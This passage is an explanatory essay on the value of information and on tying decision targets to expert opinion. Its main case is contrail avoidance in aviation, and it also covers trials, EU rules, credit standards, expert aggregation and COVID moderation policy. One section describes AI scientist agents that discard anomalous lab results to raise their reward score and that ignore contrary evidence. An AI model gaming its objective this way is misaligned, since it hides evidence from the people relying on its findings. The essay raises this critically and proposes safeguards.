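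1. Half the time it points to model 1, which raises that model's weight to 80%. The full reroute is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72 tonnes and the partial one 53, so the designer takes the full reroute.
2. The other half of the time it points to model 2, and model 1's weight falls to 20%. The full reroute is now worth −12 tonnes, the partial one 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 15 = 2, and no change 0. The designer takes the partial reroute.
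3. The average is (72 + 2) ÷ 2 = 37 tonnes, so the test is worth 7.

A test that is right only 54% of the time is worth nothing. If it points to model 2, model 1's weight falls to 46%, but the full reroute is the best choice at any weight above about 45%. Both results lead to the same action, so the average stays at 30. The 80% test is also worthless to a designer who starts with a weight of 90% on model 1, because a result pointing to model 2 only lowers that weight to 69%. Perfect information would still be worth 4 tonnes to this designer, but a test would have to be right about 92% of the time to have any value.

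The same reasoning applies to single inputs. If uncertainty about the full reroute's extra fuel could raise or lower its average saving by 2 tonnes, that saving would be between 28 and 32 tonnes, still above the partial reroute's 27.5. Learning the exact fuel figure wouldn't change the choice, so its expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is zero.

These values also depend on the decision rule. Under minimax regret, perfect information is worth 30 tonnes because it removes a maximum regret of 30 tonnes. Under maximin applied to savings, it is worth nothing. Someone using that rule keeps the original route, which saves zero, and perfect information leaves the worst case at zero because model 2 might turn out to be right. Iskandar recommends fixing the rule before seeing any results, which also stops people from choosing a rule to justify a study they favour.

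### Multiplying by the fleet

On one flight, the 80% test is worth 7 tonnes, or $350 at the $50 a tonne that the American Airlines planner used, which would pay for very little research. But a finding about a shared model applies to every flight that faces the same choice, so if 10,000 flights face it, the test is worth 70,000 tonnes, or $3.5 million. A humidity measurement ahead of one aircraft mostly helps that aircraft, and the airline has to buy another for the next flight.

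The value of a finding per flight should be multiplied by the number of flights whose route it could change, which may be much smaller than the number the fleet flies. Suppose that contrail efficacy is equally likely to be 0.37 or 0.21. The New York to London detour is worthwhile at either value, so learning the efficacy adds nothing. If the contrail were a quarter as strong, the $260 detour would avoid $315 of warming at 0.37 or $179 at 0.21. The average is $247, less than the detour costs, so a planner who didn't know the efficacy would keep the original route. Knowing that it was 0.37 would justify the detour and gain $55. There is a 50% chance of that, so the knowledge is worth an average of $27.50 on each flight of this kind.

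People also have to act on the finding. Dispatchers in the American Airlines trial released 15.4% of the contrail plans, and at that rate the test's benefit would fall from 70,000 tonnes to about 10,800. Flights that leave before the result arrives don't benefit.

### Calculations for threatened species and climate policy

Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, calculated the value of perfect information for 976 threatened species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. They considered 20 threats, including feral cats, invasive grasses and frequent fire, and for each one compared managing the threat with doing nothing. They sorted the species into 60 groups that respond in similar ways and collected estimates from 66 experts. The experts estimated how well management would reduce each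 threat, and the chance that a typical species in each group would persist for 100 years with management (b₁) and without it (b₀). The calculation then needs two averages:

gain when choosing now = max(0, E[b₁ − b₀])

gain with perfect information = E[max(0, b₁ − b₀)]

Managing threats with current knowledge raised a species' chance of persisting by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With perfect information the gain was 12.6 points, so the information was worth 9.3 points. For frequent fire, perfect information was worth 14.8 points per species. Multiplied across the 972 species and communities that fire affects, this gave a far larger total than for any other threat.

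Learning exactly how well management suppresses a threat was worth almost nothing. In the model, managing a threat could never suppress it less than leaving it alone would, so no finding about effectiveness would change the choice. Learning how species respond was worth about 6 points, because some species might do better without management.

I would treat the largest values with caution. If an expert considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, both with and without management, and the two chances are unrelated, the formula gives 16.7 points. The study's highest results are close to that, such as 16 points for three groups of birds affected by feral cats, so they may reflect how little experts know more than how much research could achieve. The two chances are probably related, since a species that does badly without management often does badly with it too, and that would lower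 the value. The fire estimates also came from a single expert, and the calculation leaves out the costs of research and management.

*The $10 Trillion Value of Better Information about the Transient Climate Response* (2015), by the economist Chris Hope, estimates how much this information is worth to climate policy. The transient response is how much the planet has warmed by the time CO2 doubles, if CO2 rises by 1% a year. Hope used PAGE09, a model of the climate and the economy, to find the best path for emissions with and without better information. Roughly halving the uncertainty about the transient response was worth $10.3 trillion in present value if the result arrived in time to adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it arrived by 2030.

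The calculation assumes that the world's governments would adjust emissions to the best path once they had the result. If they mostly ignored it, the information would be worth far less. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds that the prospects for getting the result quickly depend heavily on whether scientists are trying to measure transient warming or the eventual warming once the climate has settled.

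Information can also lose its value when the budget is too small to act on it. *Managing uncertainty in movement knowledge for environmental decisions* cites an analysis of koala conservation in which better biological knowledge was worth buying only with an extremely large budget. The knowledge mattered for decisions about habitat restoration, which a smaller programme could not afford whatever the biologists found.

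### Learning while acting

A separate study isn't the only way to learn. Williams and Johnson (2018), in *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems*, compare it with learning from the results of management itself, an approach called *adaptive management*. Managers list the competing models, act on the current weights, compare each model's prediction with what happened, and update:

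new weight ∝ old weight × the probability the model gave to the observed result

If two models start with equal weights, and one gave the observed outcome a 30% probability while the other gave it 10%, their new weights are 75% and 25%.

The United States has set duck-hunting rules this way since 1995. For mallards, the Fish and Wildlife Service started with four models, which differed on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them, and on how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Each year it compared the models' predictions with a population survey, adjusted the weight it gave each model, and chose the hunting rules without waiting for biologists to settle the dispute.

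Managers can also choose an action partly because its result will be informative. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this *exploration*. A planner that always takes the route with the best record may never discover that another is better. One common remedy adds a bonus for routes with few trials:

score = average saving so far + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of flights, n is the number that took the route being scored, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose 95 flights have gone north and saved an average of 20 tonnes each, while 5 have gone south and saved an average of 15. With c at 10 tonnes, north scores 22.2 and south scores 24.6, so the next flight goes south.

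Exploration only helps if somebody measures the real outcome. If the savings are estimated with the contrail model CoCiP, trying more routes will never reveal an error in CoCiP. A land planner has a harder problem, because results can take decades and some experiments are irreversible.

#### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step has a hidden cost if information is on its way. Suppose draining a peat bog for farmland brings 10 units of benefit per decade. The undrained bog is worth either 16 or 0 units per decade, with equal probability, and ecologists will know which in ten years. Over two decades, the choices are worth:

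- Drain now: 10 + 10 = 20.
- Keep the bog for a decade, then drain it whatever the ecologists find: 8 + 10 = 18.
- Keep the bog for a decade, then decide using their result: 8 + (16 + 10) ÷ 2 = 21.

An analyst who ignored the coming result would drain the bog, since 20 is more than 18. Being able to use the result adds 3 units to the value of keeping the bog, bringing it to 21 and making waiting the best choice. Economists call those 3 units the *quasi-option value*, which would be zero if nobody were studying the bog.

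Rerouting flights is much easier to reverse. An airline can stop at any time, and only the CO2 from the extra fuel stays in the air. A scheme that pays airlines for avoided warming would be harder to undo once they had planned around it. Shine and Lee ask how airlines could earn credit if nobody can be confident that a detour reduced the flight's overall climate impact.

### Contrail trials as purchases of information

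The American Airlines trial ran for 17 weeks from January 2025 and covered 28 pairs of cities. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair to a treatment or control group. They counted only flights with forecast contrails of at least 10 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. In the treatment group, dispatchers saw a contrail-avoiding plan alongside the ordinary ones and could release either kind. Dispatchers and pilots didn't know which flights were controls, and the researchers matched contrails to flights only after the trial had ended.

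Sankar and colleagues compared three sets of flights with the 1,172 controls, adjusting for aircraft type:

| Flights | Number | Reduction in visible contrail per km (95% interval) | Change in fuel use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treatment flights | 1,232 | 11.6% (2.1 to 20.3) | −0.55% (−1.06 to −0.03) |
| Contrail plan released | 190 | 29.5% (9.7 to 46.0) | +0.30% (−0.65 to 1.28) |
| Contrail plan released and flown | 112 | 62.0% (47.1 to 75.3) | +0.02% (−1.17 to 1.16) |

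Only the top row has the full protection of random assignment, because dispatchers chose which plans to release. They told the researchers they released fewer when busy, and busy periods may coincide with storms. To check whether this affected the result, the team compared the 112 flights with the ordinary plans the software had drawn up for them. In that comparison, the forecast contrail distance fell by 49.2%, so most of the 62.0% reduction seems to be a real effect.

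The 11.6% reduction looks too high to come from rerouting alone. If 15.4% of flights cut their contrails by 29.5% and the rest flew as usual, the whole group's reduction would be about 4.5%. That figure is inside the interval, so chance or differences between routes could explain the rest.

The trial was too small to measure the extra fuel use. Simulations estimate it at 0.1–0.2% across an airline's flights, but the trial's estimate from 112 flights is uncertain by more than a percentage point either way. Reducing that uncertainty to a tenth of a point would take about 15,000 such flights.

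Flight crews might follow a larger share of plans if they had more information. In a later trial with Cathay Pacific, pilots saw live forecasts on the flight deck, and more than 80 of about 100 targeted flights followed contrail-avoidance routes, according to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*.

#### Operation Blue Skies

Britain's Operation Blue Skies is meant to gather information about a whole airspace. Its budget is £5 million over 30 months, including £2.65 million from the Department for Transport and £1.4 million in staff time and computing from Google, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), whose programme funds it. The tests take place over the eastern North Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, on days with less traffic. That airspace has over 1,000 flights a day and accounts for about 5% of the world's contrail warming, according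 to *Operation Blue Skies*, an announcement by the research group Contrails.org.

Controllers will move 1–5% of the flights passing through during the tests. Paul Hodgson, Google's technical lead, said in Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026) that this would be enough to show a statistically significant reduction across the airspace. A test at this scale can also show whether controllers can move several aircraft out of the same humid region at once.

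Google supplies forecasts and also tracks the results by satellite, so the trial needs outside evaluators. Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge are doing the evaluation, but they aren't complete outsiders. Marc Stettler, who leads Imperial's part, co-authored the American Airlines study and listed an affiliation in it with Contrails.org, a partner in Blue Skies. Publishing the analysis plan before the results come in would help answer doubts about the evaluators' independence.

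At $50 a tonne, £5 million corresponds to about 135,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If the trial were as informative as the hypothetical 80% test, it would recover its cost after about 19,000 flights that faced that choice. If one in ten flights through this airspace faced it, that would take a little over six months.

#### What the trials can settle

| Dispute | What these trials can show | What else would help |
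|---|---|---|
| Do the forecasts lead aircraft away from contrails? | Yes, for contrails that satellites can see | Sharper satellite images |
| Does the total amount of contrail in an airspace fall? | Blue Skies can test this | Trials in other regions |
| How much extra fuel do detours burn? | Only a rough limit | Many more flights |
| How much heat do the avoided contrails trap? | Not directly | Satellite measurements of heat and sunlight |
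| How much does that heat warm the surface? | No | Several independent climate models |
| Which climate metric should the planner use? | No | A decision by policymakers |

In Imperial College London's *World's first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation's climate impact*, Sebastian Eastham, one of the evaluators, says "one big question" for Blue Skies is whether the forecasts are accurate enough, far enough ahead. Even with a good answer, researchers would still need a model to estimate how much warming was prevented. Satellites also miss some contrails. Sankar and colleagues cite a simulation in which, under clear skies, the contrails that satellites could see at some point made up 57% of total contrail length but trapped 97% of the heat. If that holds in cloudier conditions too, the missed contrails matter less than their length suggests.

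Research on how much heat contrails trap and how much sunlight they reflect can be cheaper than a trial because it can use existing satellite data. The satellite estimate by Sonabend-W and colleagues differs from CoCiP's mainly on daytime cooling, so a planner that handles daytime flights would probably gain more from research on cooling than on trapped heat. Research on cooling is worth nothing to a planner that reroutes only night flights whose contrails disappear before sunrise.

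### Acting now or waiting

Airlines can act while the research is under way. Suppose 1,000 flights a year face the invented choice for ten years, and a study will identify the right model after two years. If airlines use the full reroute until then, they can expect to save 2 × 30,000 + 8 × 50,000 = 460,000 tonnes, compared with 400,000 if they keep the original routes until the result arrives and 300,000 if there is no study. The study is therefore worth 160,000 tonnes, and waiting for its result before rerouting would lose 60,000 of those tonnes.

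Waiting is better than acting now if acting would do harm on average, be irreversible, or spoil the study. Rerouting every flight, for instance, would leave no ordinary flights for comparison. Airlines can avoid that by leaving a random share of flights on their usual routes.

Kunkel, López de la Osa García and Vitry (2026) write in *Managing complexity*, a report for the campaign group Transport & Environment, that "we already know enough to act." They point out that less than 3% of flights caused 80% of contrail warming in 2019, so few flights would have to change course. If the contrail models were systematically wrong, they argue, the worst result would be a small increase in CO2 from unnecessary detours.

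That understates the worst case, because a detour can also lead an aircraft into humid air. In the least favourable forecast for the London to Newark flight, the detour added about 210 tonnes. Their actual proposal is more cautious. It starts with autumn and winter nights, which account for 25% of Europe's contrail warming but only 10% of its traffic. Models and observations also agree better at night.

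*The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* calculates that each year of delay in starting a worldwide rollout makes the world about 0.003°C warmer in 2050. Waiting until 2045 would be worse for the climate than starting in 2035 with a method that prevents only 25% of contrail warming. The study gives a method that weak a better than 90% chance of helping the climate, even if it raised fuel use by 10%.

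Shine and Lee doubt an assumption behind these figures, that avoidance prevents at least a quarter of the warming. They distrust the humidity forecasts and argue that nobody can confirm whether a detour helped. They prefer to cut wasted fuel in air traffic management and to develop cleaner fuels, which reduce CO2 and may also produce weaker contrails. John Green, who co-chaired the conference that prompted their article, replied that their points had once been valid but ignored recent advances. In his 2024 talk *Contrail Avoidance*, Shine asked whether airlines could reliably quantify the benefit or guarantee that avoidance would not backfire, and still answered "no".

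The American Airlines trial has since weakened the objection about forecasts. Flights that followed the plan made far fewer visible contrails, and the plan used forecasts from a model trained on satellite images, which may be more accurate than the weather forecasts Shine and Lee had in mind. Their objection to claiming a precise benefit still holds, because the trial's warming figures came from CoCiP.

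The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their articles suggest. Blue Skies should finish in early 2029, six years before the earliest rollout in the delay study, so waiting for its results need not delay that rollout. Jessie Smith, the delay study's lead author, says large-scale testing comes first but nobody should wait for perfect conditions (Collins, *Changing flight paths could slash aviation's climate impact, study suggests*). It seems well justified to start rerouting flights now to avoid the strongest night-time contrails, with a randomly chosen control group. Paying airlines by the tonne for the warming they avoid does not seem well justified, at least until someone can measure the avoided warming.

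### How a fixed target hides its own errors

A system can calculate the value of information correctly and still assign no value to research that would test its own target. Suppose designers build a planner to maximize savings under model 1. The planner takes the full reroute and scores 100 whatever a study finds about model 2, so it values the study at zero. If the designers give the two models equal weight, the study is worth 20 tonnes per flight by their standard.

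A system that optimizes toward a contested objective can dismiss anomalies as noise. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that searches for battery materials and earns a reward when simulation and experiment agree. If a material conducts much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the system might discard the material, which would improve the score but remove possible evidence that the simulation is wrong.

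This example is hypothetical, but Bisht and colleagues also cite more than 25,000 test runs of AI agents on scientific tasks in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Newer agents may do better, though a more capable agent with the same reward would still gain by dropping the material.

Sensible data cleaning can have a similar effect. The software that matched contrails to flights in the American Airlines trial rejects a match if the contrail's estimated altitude differs from the flight's by more than 1,615 metres. On synthetic data, this rule raised the share of correct matches from 71.4% to 79.4%. But if the altitude estimates were consistently wrong in certain weather, the rule would also remove the cases that could reveal the error.

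Designers can keep rejected cases and have someone look for patterns in them, preferably someone whose work isn't judged by the planner's score. They can also set aside part of the measurement budget for randomly chosen flights, including some where the planner predicts no contrail. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists keep a lasting record of their hypotheses and their confidence in each one, and choose the next experiment by how much they expect to learn from it. A flight planner's hypotheses would have to include the possibility that its contrail model is wrong.

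## Tying a target to expert opinion that changes

When evidence turns up that a system's scientific model is wrong, somebody needs the authority to change the target. Many designers would rather leave that to experts, so they have to decide how to write expert opinion into the system. They can copy a number from that opinion, name a document or model, or tell the system to follow the current position of a particular expert body.

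### Three ways to write the target down

| Specification | Who can change it | How fast | How people can capture or game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Whoever runs the system | Whenever someone edits the setting, which may be never | Lobby once, when the designers pick the number, then resist any change |
| A named document or model | Its publisher issues a new version, and the system's owner adopts it | Usually every few years | Write the document, or exploit its known flaws until the next version |
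| Whatever body X currently holds | Body X, without asking the owner | Overnight | Influence who sits on the body, who funds it or how it words its advice |

A fixed number is the easiest target to audit, but also the easiest to forget to revise, as hospitals found with the 80–110 mg/dL blood-sugar range. Tying the target to a named version of a standard lets the target's owner control when it changes. US federal agencies have to do this. A regulation that adopts an outside technical standard covers only the edition the agency approved, so a private standards committee can't rewrite the law by publishing a new one. The drawback is that an agency can go on enforcing an edition that its publisher has abandoned.

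Tying a target to an expert body's current position is the fastest way to incorporate corrections, but it also lets in changes that have little to do with evidence. Many American states tied vaccine rules to the recommendations of a federal advisory committee. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members, saying this would restore public trust, and in December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine. Several states rewrote their laws so that officials could follow other medical bodies. A system tied to the committee's recommendations would have changed its target with no way to detect whether the cause was new evidence or new members.

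### What the European scheme prescribes

Since January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2493* (2024) has required airlines to monitor the non-CO2 warming their jets cause, which comes mainly from contrails and nitrogen oxides. Its rules mix the three kinds of specification.

The metric is fixed. For each flight, an airline calculates and reports tonnes of CO2-equivalent from total forcing over 20, 50 and 100 years. Reporting all three is sensible because the choice of horizon is a value choice, and this way regulators don't have to decide which is right. The three figures can differ a lot. A contrail that counts as 22 tonnes over 100 years counts as roughly 80 over 20 years.

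The regulation lists what a contrail model must cover, such as the aircraft, its fuel and the weather along the route, but doesn't name one, so the model can change. Airlines can use the Commission's software, NEATS, which the annex describes as relying on "state-of-art models". In practice the contrail model is CoCiP, according to Borella, Steer and colleagues. Airlines must also adjust for efficacy, as defined "in this Regulation and in NEATS", unless they can show this is impossible.

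The two parts of the target change through different procedures. To drop the 20-year horizon, the Commission would have to amend the regulation and put the change to a committee of member-state officials. For the software, the regulation requires only that NEATS "be updated as appropriate", with no timetable and no test of what is appropriate. That makes it easy to bring in better science, but a software update could also move the reported totals more than a change in the law would. If an update lowered contrail efficacy from 0.42 to 0.21, every flight's contrail figure would halve, and anyone comparing two years' reports would see a large improvement that no airline had made. Each figure therefore needs to be reported with its software version so that readers can identify such changes.

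The drafters included safeguards against gaming. If an airline leaves out data, the calculation uses default values, which must always produce a higher figure than the real data would. For example, if the airline doesn't report its fuel's composition, the calculation assumes the dirtiest fuel the technical standard allows. Airlines can use their own software or a supplier's, which might tempt them to choose a model that gives lower figures, but the Commission must approve each tool first and all tools must use the same weather data. EU Reporter's *Commission and Eurocontrol launch platform to improve monitoring* (2026) covers the third version of NEATS, which lets airlines, verifiers and authorities do all the work in one system. NEATS can also fill gaps in flight records automatically, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU aviation tracker tackles contrails and gaps in climate reporting*.

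The scope of the scheme may be a bigger weakness than the model. For 2025 and 2026, airlines only have to report flights within the European Economic Area and departures to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In BusinessGreen's *Study*, Stone reports an analysis which found that excluding long-haul flights would leave out 67% of the contrail warming. The industry can still lobby over which flights count, even if it can't change the science.

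#### From reporting to money

So far nobody pays for these tonnes. The regulation keeps the reporting separate from carbon pricing, and its stated purpose is to help validate the science. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Voorstel ETS herziening* (Dutch for "proposal to revise the ETS", the EU's emissions trading system) proposed using emission allowances to support cost-effective cuts in contrail warming. *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes free allowances for airlines that successfully avoid warming contrails. Climate Catalyst's *Made in Europe, flying worldwide* describes them as going to airlines that build contrail forecasts into their flight planning, and puts them at 0.1% of verified emissions.

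Paying airlines for successful avoidance requires a trusted estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so they would gain from any model that exaggerates contrails on the original route. A flat 0.1% payment for using forecasts avoids this problem because the airline only has to prove that it used them. An airline with 10 million tonnes of verified emissions would get 10,000 allowances whatever CoCiP calculated. This payment is hard to game, but it gives the airline no reason to pick the flights where avoiding contrails matters most.

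Parliament and the member states have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026). The target for agreement is early 2027. The wider coverage of flights would start in 2029, according to GreenAir News.

### A credit standard with a version number

Gold Standard, an organisation that certifies climate projects, already has rules for turning an avoided contrail into a credit. Gold Standard's *Contrail Prevention to Reduce Aviation's Non-CO2 Climate Impacts* (2026) is version 1.0, dated 8 July 2026, with the next planned update on 8 July 2029. The calculation is

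credit = warming of the original flight plan − warming of the flight as flown − CO2 from extra fuel

For the New York to London flight described earlier, that would be 128 − 2 − 1.6, or about 124 tonnes. Those contrail figures assume an efficacy of 0.37. If a later version used Bickel's 0.21, the same flight would earn about 70 tonnes.

Gold Standard anticipated this by giving credits a vintage and stating that credits calculated with different atmospheric or contrail models are "not directly comparable". Companies also can't use the credits to offset CO2 emissions. These rules limit the damage from a bad model, because nobody has to revise their carbon accounts when the model is corrected, but they also make the credits less attractive to buy.

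The document describes its uncertainties fairly openly. It uses CoCiP, and the calculation's constant for the share of soot particles that grow ice probably comes from test flights on a 49% biofuel blend. The formula may therefore assume too few ice crystals for ordinary jet fuel. But developers can use that formula until 2029, unless Gold Standard revises it early.

Developers may also substitute other models if they can show "equivalent or superior fidelity" to contrail properties. This lets them use better science between revisions, but it also lets them try several acceptable models and keep the one that produces the most credits. Scientists have too few measurements of individual contrails to catch this easily. Requiring developers to choose a model before the flights, and to publish CoCiP's results alongside that model's, would help.

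Another risk is that the standard describes an approach developed by a GE Aerospace business that works on contrail avoidance. This is normal in a new field, where people with expertise are often selling it, but it is still a reason for someone without a commercial stake to write version 2.

### Combining experts who disagree

All of this assumes that experts share an opinion to which the target can be tied. When they disagree, the simplest remedy is to average their judgements, which is hard to beat because independent errors partly cancel.

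Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis in Delft, developed a method in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Each expert answers the questions being studied and a set of these test questions, called *seed questions*, from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For every quantity, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

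The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It comes from comparing

2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers in each range and p is the share expected. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a calibration cutoff, here 0.05, get no weight.

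Suppose three invented experts answer ten seed questions:

| Expert | True answers in each range, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 80% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 20% |
| Cleo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3 | 0% |

Cleo gives the most precise answers but is wrong far too often. Ben is somewhat overconfident, but his narrower ranges partly make up for it. Asked for the chance that contrail efficacy is below 0.3, Ana says 40%, Ben 80% and Cleo 95%. The plain average is 72%, while Cooke's weights (0.8 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 0 for Cleo) give 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48%.

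#### Which method predicts better

The best test of performance weighting is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 professional studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. In 2021 Cooke and two colleagues examined 530 experts and found that differences in accuracy within panels were far too large to be due to luck, which must be true for the method to work.

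Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had found weaker evidence for performance weights. In 2008 he reanalysed 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time, and performance weights did better in only nine, which could easily happen by chance. Cooke objected that leaving out questions one at a time is biased against his method. The later, larger comparison favours Cooke, though he was one of its authors. The advantage seems real, but it depends on finding good seed questions.

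That is a serious limit for contested science. Organisers can ask contrail experts how many contrails a satellite will record next month, but accurate answers may be little evidence that those experts can predict how the climate will respond over 50 years. For a question about values, such as how much a rare orchid is worth, there are no seed questions.

#### Keeping the minority view separate

Averaging can also hide what the experts disagree about. For example, the detour to avoid the contrail from earlier that is a quarter as strong as the New York flight's costs $260. It avoids $357 of warming at an efficacy of 0.42 and $179 at 0.21. A planner that uses the average, 0.315, gets $268 and reroutes the flight for a gain of $8. That is the correct choice by expected value if both estimates get equal weight. But the planner's records would show a small, safe gain even though half the experts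 think the detour loses $81.

Designers can instead keep the minority view as a separate model, with its own weight and its own column in the table of outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something similar for sea level in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, then stated separately that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because some scientists think ice sheets may collapse in ways that most models leave out. A planner can use the likely range for a beach car park but needs the higher figure for a nuclear power station, and averaging the two would have hidden that figure.

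Giving dissenting views their own models only works if somebody limits which views qualify. Otherwise, a well-funded group could get its own model included by paying for a few papers. A reasonable condition is that a minority view must make a prediction that could fail, and that the view loses weight if the prediction fails.

### Experts who share sources

If ten experts have all read the same papers, their agreement isn't ten times as much evidence as one expert's opinion. Adding more experts soon stops helping, and the same is true of adding more reward models. Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that if experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, even a panel of a thousand provides no more information than 1.25 independent experts would.

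In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the citations between them to trace how a claim about a protein in diseased muscle became accepted. Four papers with supporting data, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to the primary evidence, and six papers with contrary data received the other 6%. A survey of specialists would have found a strong consensus, even though it was based on very little evidence.

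How to combine two opinions depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start out thinking a contrail is as likely to warm as to cool, and each then arrives at 80% for warming. If both read the same satellite image, the combined estimate is 80%. If each saw independent evidence, the odds multiply, so 4 to 1 from each becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging gives 80% in both cases. Panels should therefore record which data and models each expert relied on. For contrails, a large share of experts would list the same model, CoCiP.

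### Taking an expert's probability as one's own

Philosophers have a precise version of deference. To treat someone as an expert about a claim H is to satisfy

P(H, given that the expert's probability for H is x) = x

Someone who defers to an expert and learns that the expert puts the chance of rain at 70% will also put it at 70%. The case for deferring is strong when the expert has all of that person's evidence, plus more, and reasons well from it. The person can then expect the expert's probability to be more accurate than their own, and to become less accurate if adjusted toward their old opinion.

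Experts often lack evidence that the people relying on them have. For example, an airline may know that a humidity sensor has been faulty all week when the forecaster doesn't. Ned Hall and Adam Elga distinguish an expert who has more information from one who is better at judging information. If the forecaster is the second kind, the airline should use the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the sensor. A system that only imports published probabilities can't obtain that revised figure.

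Deferring to experts is harder when they disagree. Someone might want to adopt a forecaster's probability when they hear from only one of two forecasters, and take a weighted average when they hear from both and the probabilities differ. Dmitri Gallow proved in 2018 that no coherent set of probabilities can do this if the forecasters might disagree. Averaging may still be a decent rule of thumb, but it can't be full deference to both. Somebody has to judge how reliable each forecaster is and how much they overlap, which is the kind of judgement deference was supposed to avoid.

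An outsider may also be unable to tell who the experts are. In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a novice can use: how well each side answers the other's arguments, what other experts think, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He argued that track records are the most useful, since a novice who can't follow the astronomy can still check whether a predicted eclipse happened. Nobody yet has that kind of record on whether an avoided contrail would have warmed the planet.

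Official bodies seldom publish probabilities. They issue recommendations, which combine a belief about facts with a judgment about trade-offs, or they say there is "no evidence" for something. "No evidence" can mean that good studies found nothing or that nobody has looked. A system that treats both cases as "false" is deferring to a claim the body did not make.

### COVID-19 rules tied to health authorities

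Social media companies tried the pointer approach on a very large scale during the pandemic. From May 2020, YouTube banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the World Health Organization (WHO) or local health authorities. Facebook drew up a list of false claims with advice from the WHO and others, and the list grew to about 80 claims. By July 2022, its parent company, Meta, had removed more than 25 million posts. Twitter removed about 97,000 posts and suspended more than 11,000 accounts before it stopped enforcing its policy in November 2022.

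Most of the claims the companies targeted, such as the claim that 5G masts spread the disease, were false and remain so. The companies did less well on two subjects.

*The origin of the virus.* On 8 February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. In March a WHO-led team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the same day that all hypotheses remained open. Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, after 107 days, as President Biden ordered an intelligence review. The WHO's advisers still had not ruled out a laboratory origin in June 2025, though they thought the available evidence favoured a spread from animals. Facebook had turned an open question into a settled one. (A leak of a natural virus is also a different claim from a man-made virus, a distinction that often got lost.)

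The American health agency CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the public on 3 April 2020, but the WHO did not advise the public to wear them until 5 June. For those two months, an American who repeated the CDC's advice contradicted the WHO's, and a rule that names both authorities doesn't settle which to follow. In August 2021, YouTube suspended Senator Rand Paul for a week over a video claiming that most over-the-counter masks don't work. Five months later, the CDC stated that loosely woven cloth masks protect least and respirators most. This brought the CDC's position closer to Paul's claim, though he had still overstated it.

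Meta and YouTube kept their COVID-19 misinformation rules after the WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023. Meta lifted its rules the next month in countries that had also ended their emergencies, and YouTube retired the last of its own in December 2024.

There were good reasons for such rules. Hundreds of Iranians died in early 2020 after drinking methanol, many of them believing that alcohol would protect them from COVID-19. In a randomized experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, seeing vaccine misinformation reduced the share of people who said they would definitely get vaccinated by about 6 percentage points in both Britain and the United States. Moderators can't evaluate virology, and pointing to a health authority at least gave users a public standard they could check rather than a company's private opinion.

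The benefit may have been smaller than the companies hoped. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that unflagged material on Facebook, including accurate but misleading stories such as a report of a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination, did about 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as posts flagged as false, because many more people saw it.

It seems right to remove a claim that could kill someone this week, even when an authority's advice is provisional. Claims about the origin of the virus posed no such danger. Leaving those posts up with a label would have done little harm, and Facebook would not have been enforcing a certainty that the WHO itself did not have. In April 2023 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended that the company reassess each claim on its list separately.

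### How fast guidelines go out of date

Medical guidelines give the best evidence on how often a target tied to expert opinion needs updating. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues assessed whether 17 American guidelines were still valid. They estimated that half would be outdated after 5.8 years and one in ten after 3.6 years, so they suggested a review every three years. Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines and found that about 8% were out of date after one year and 22% after four.

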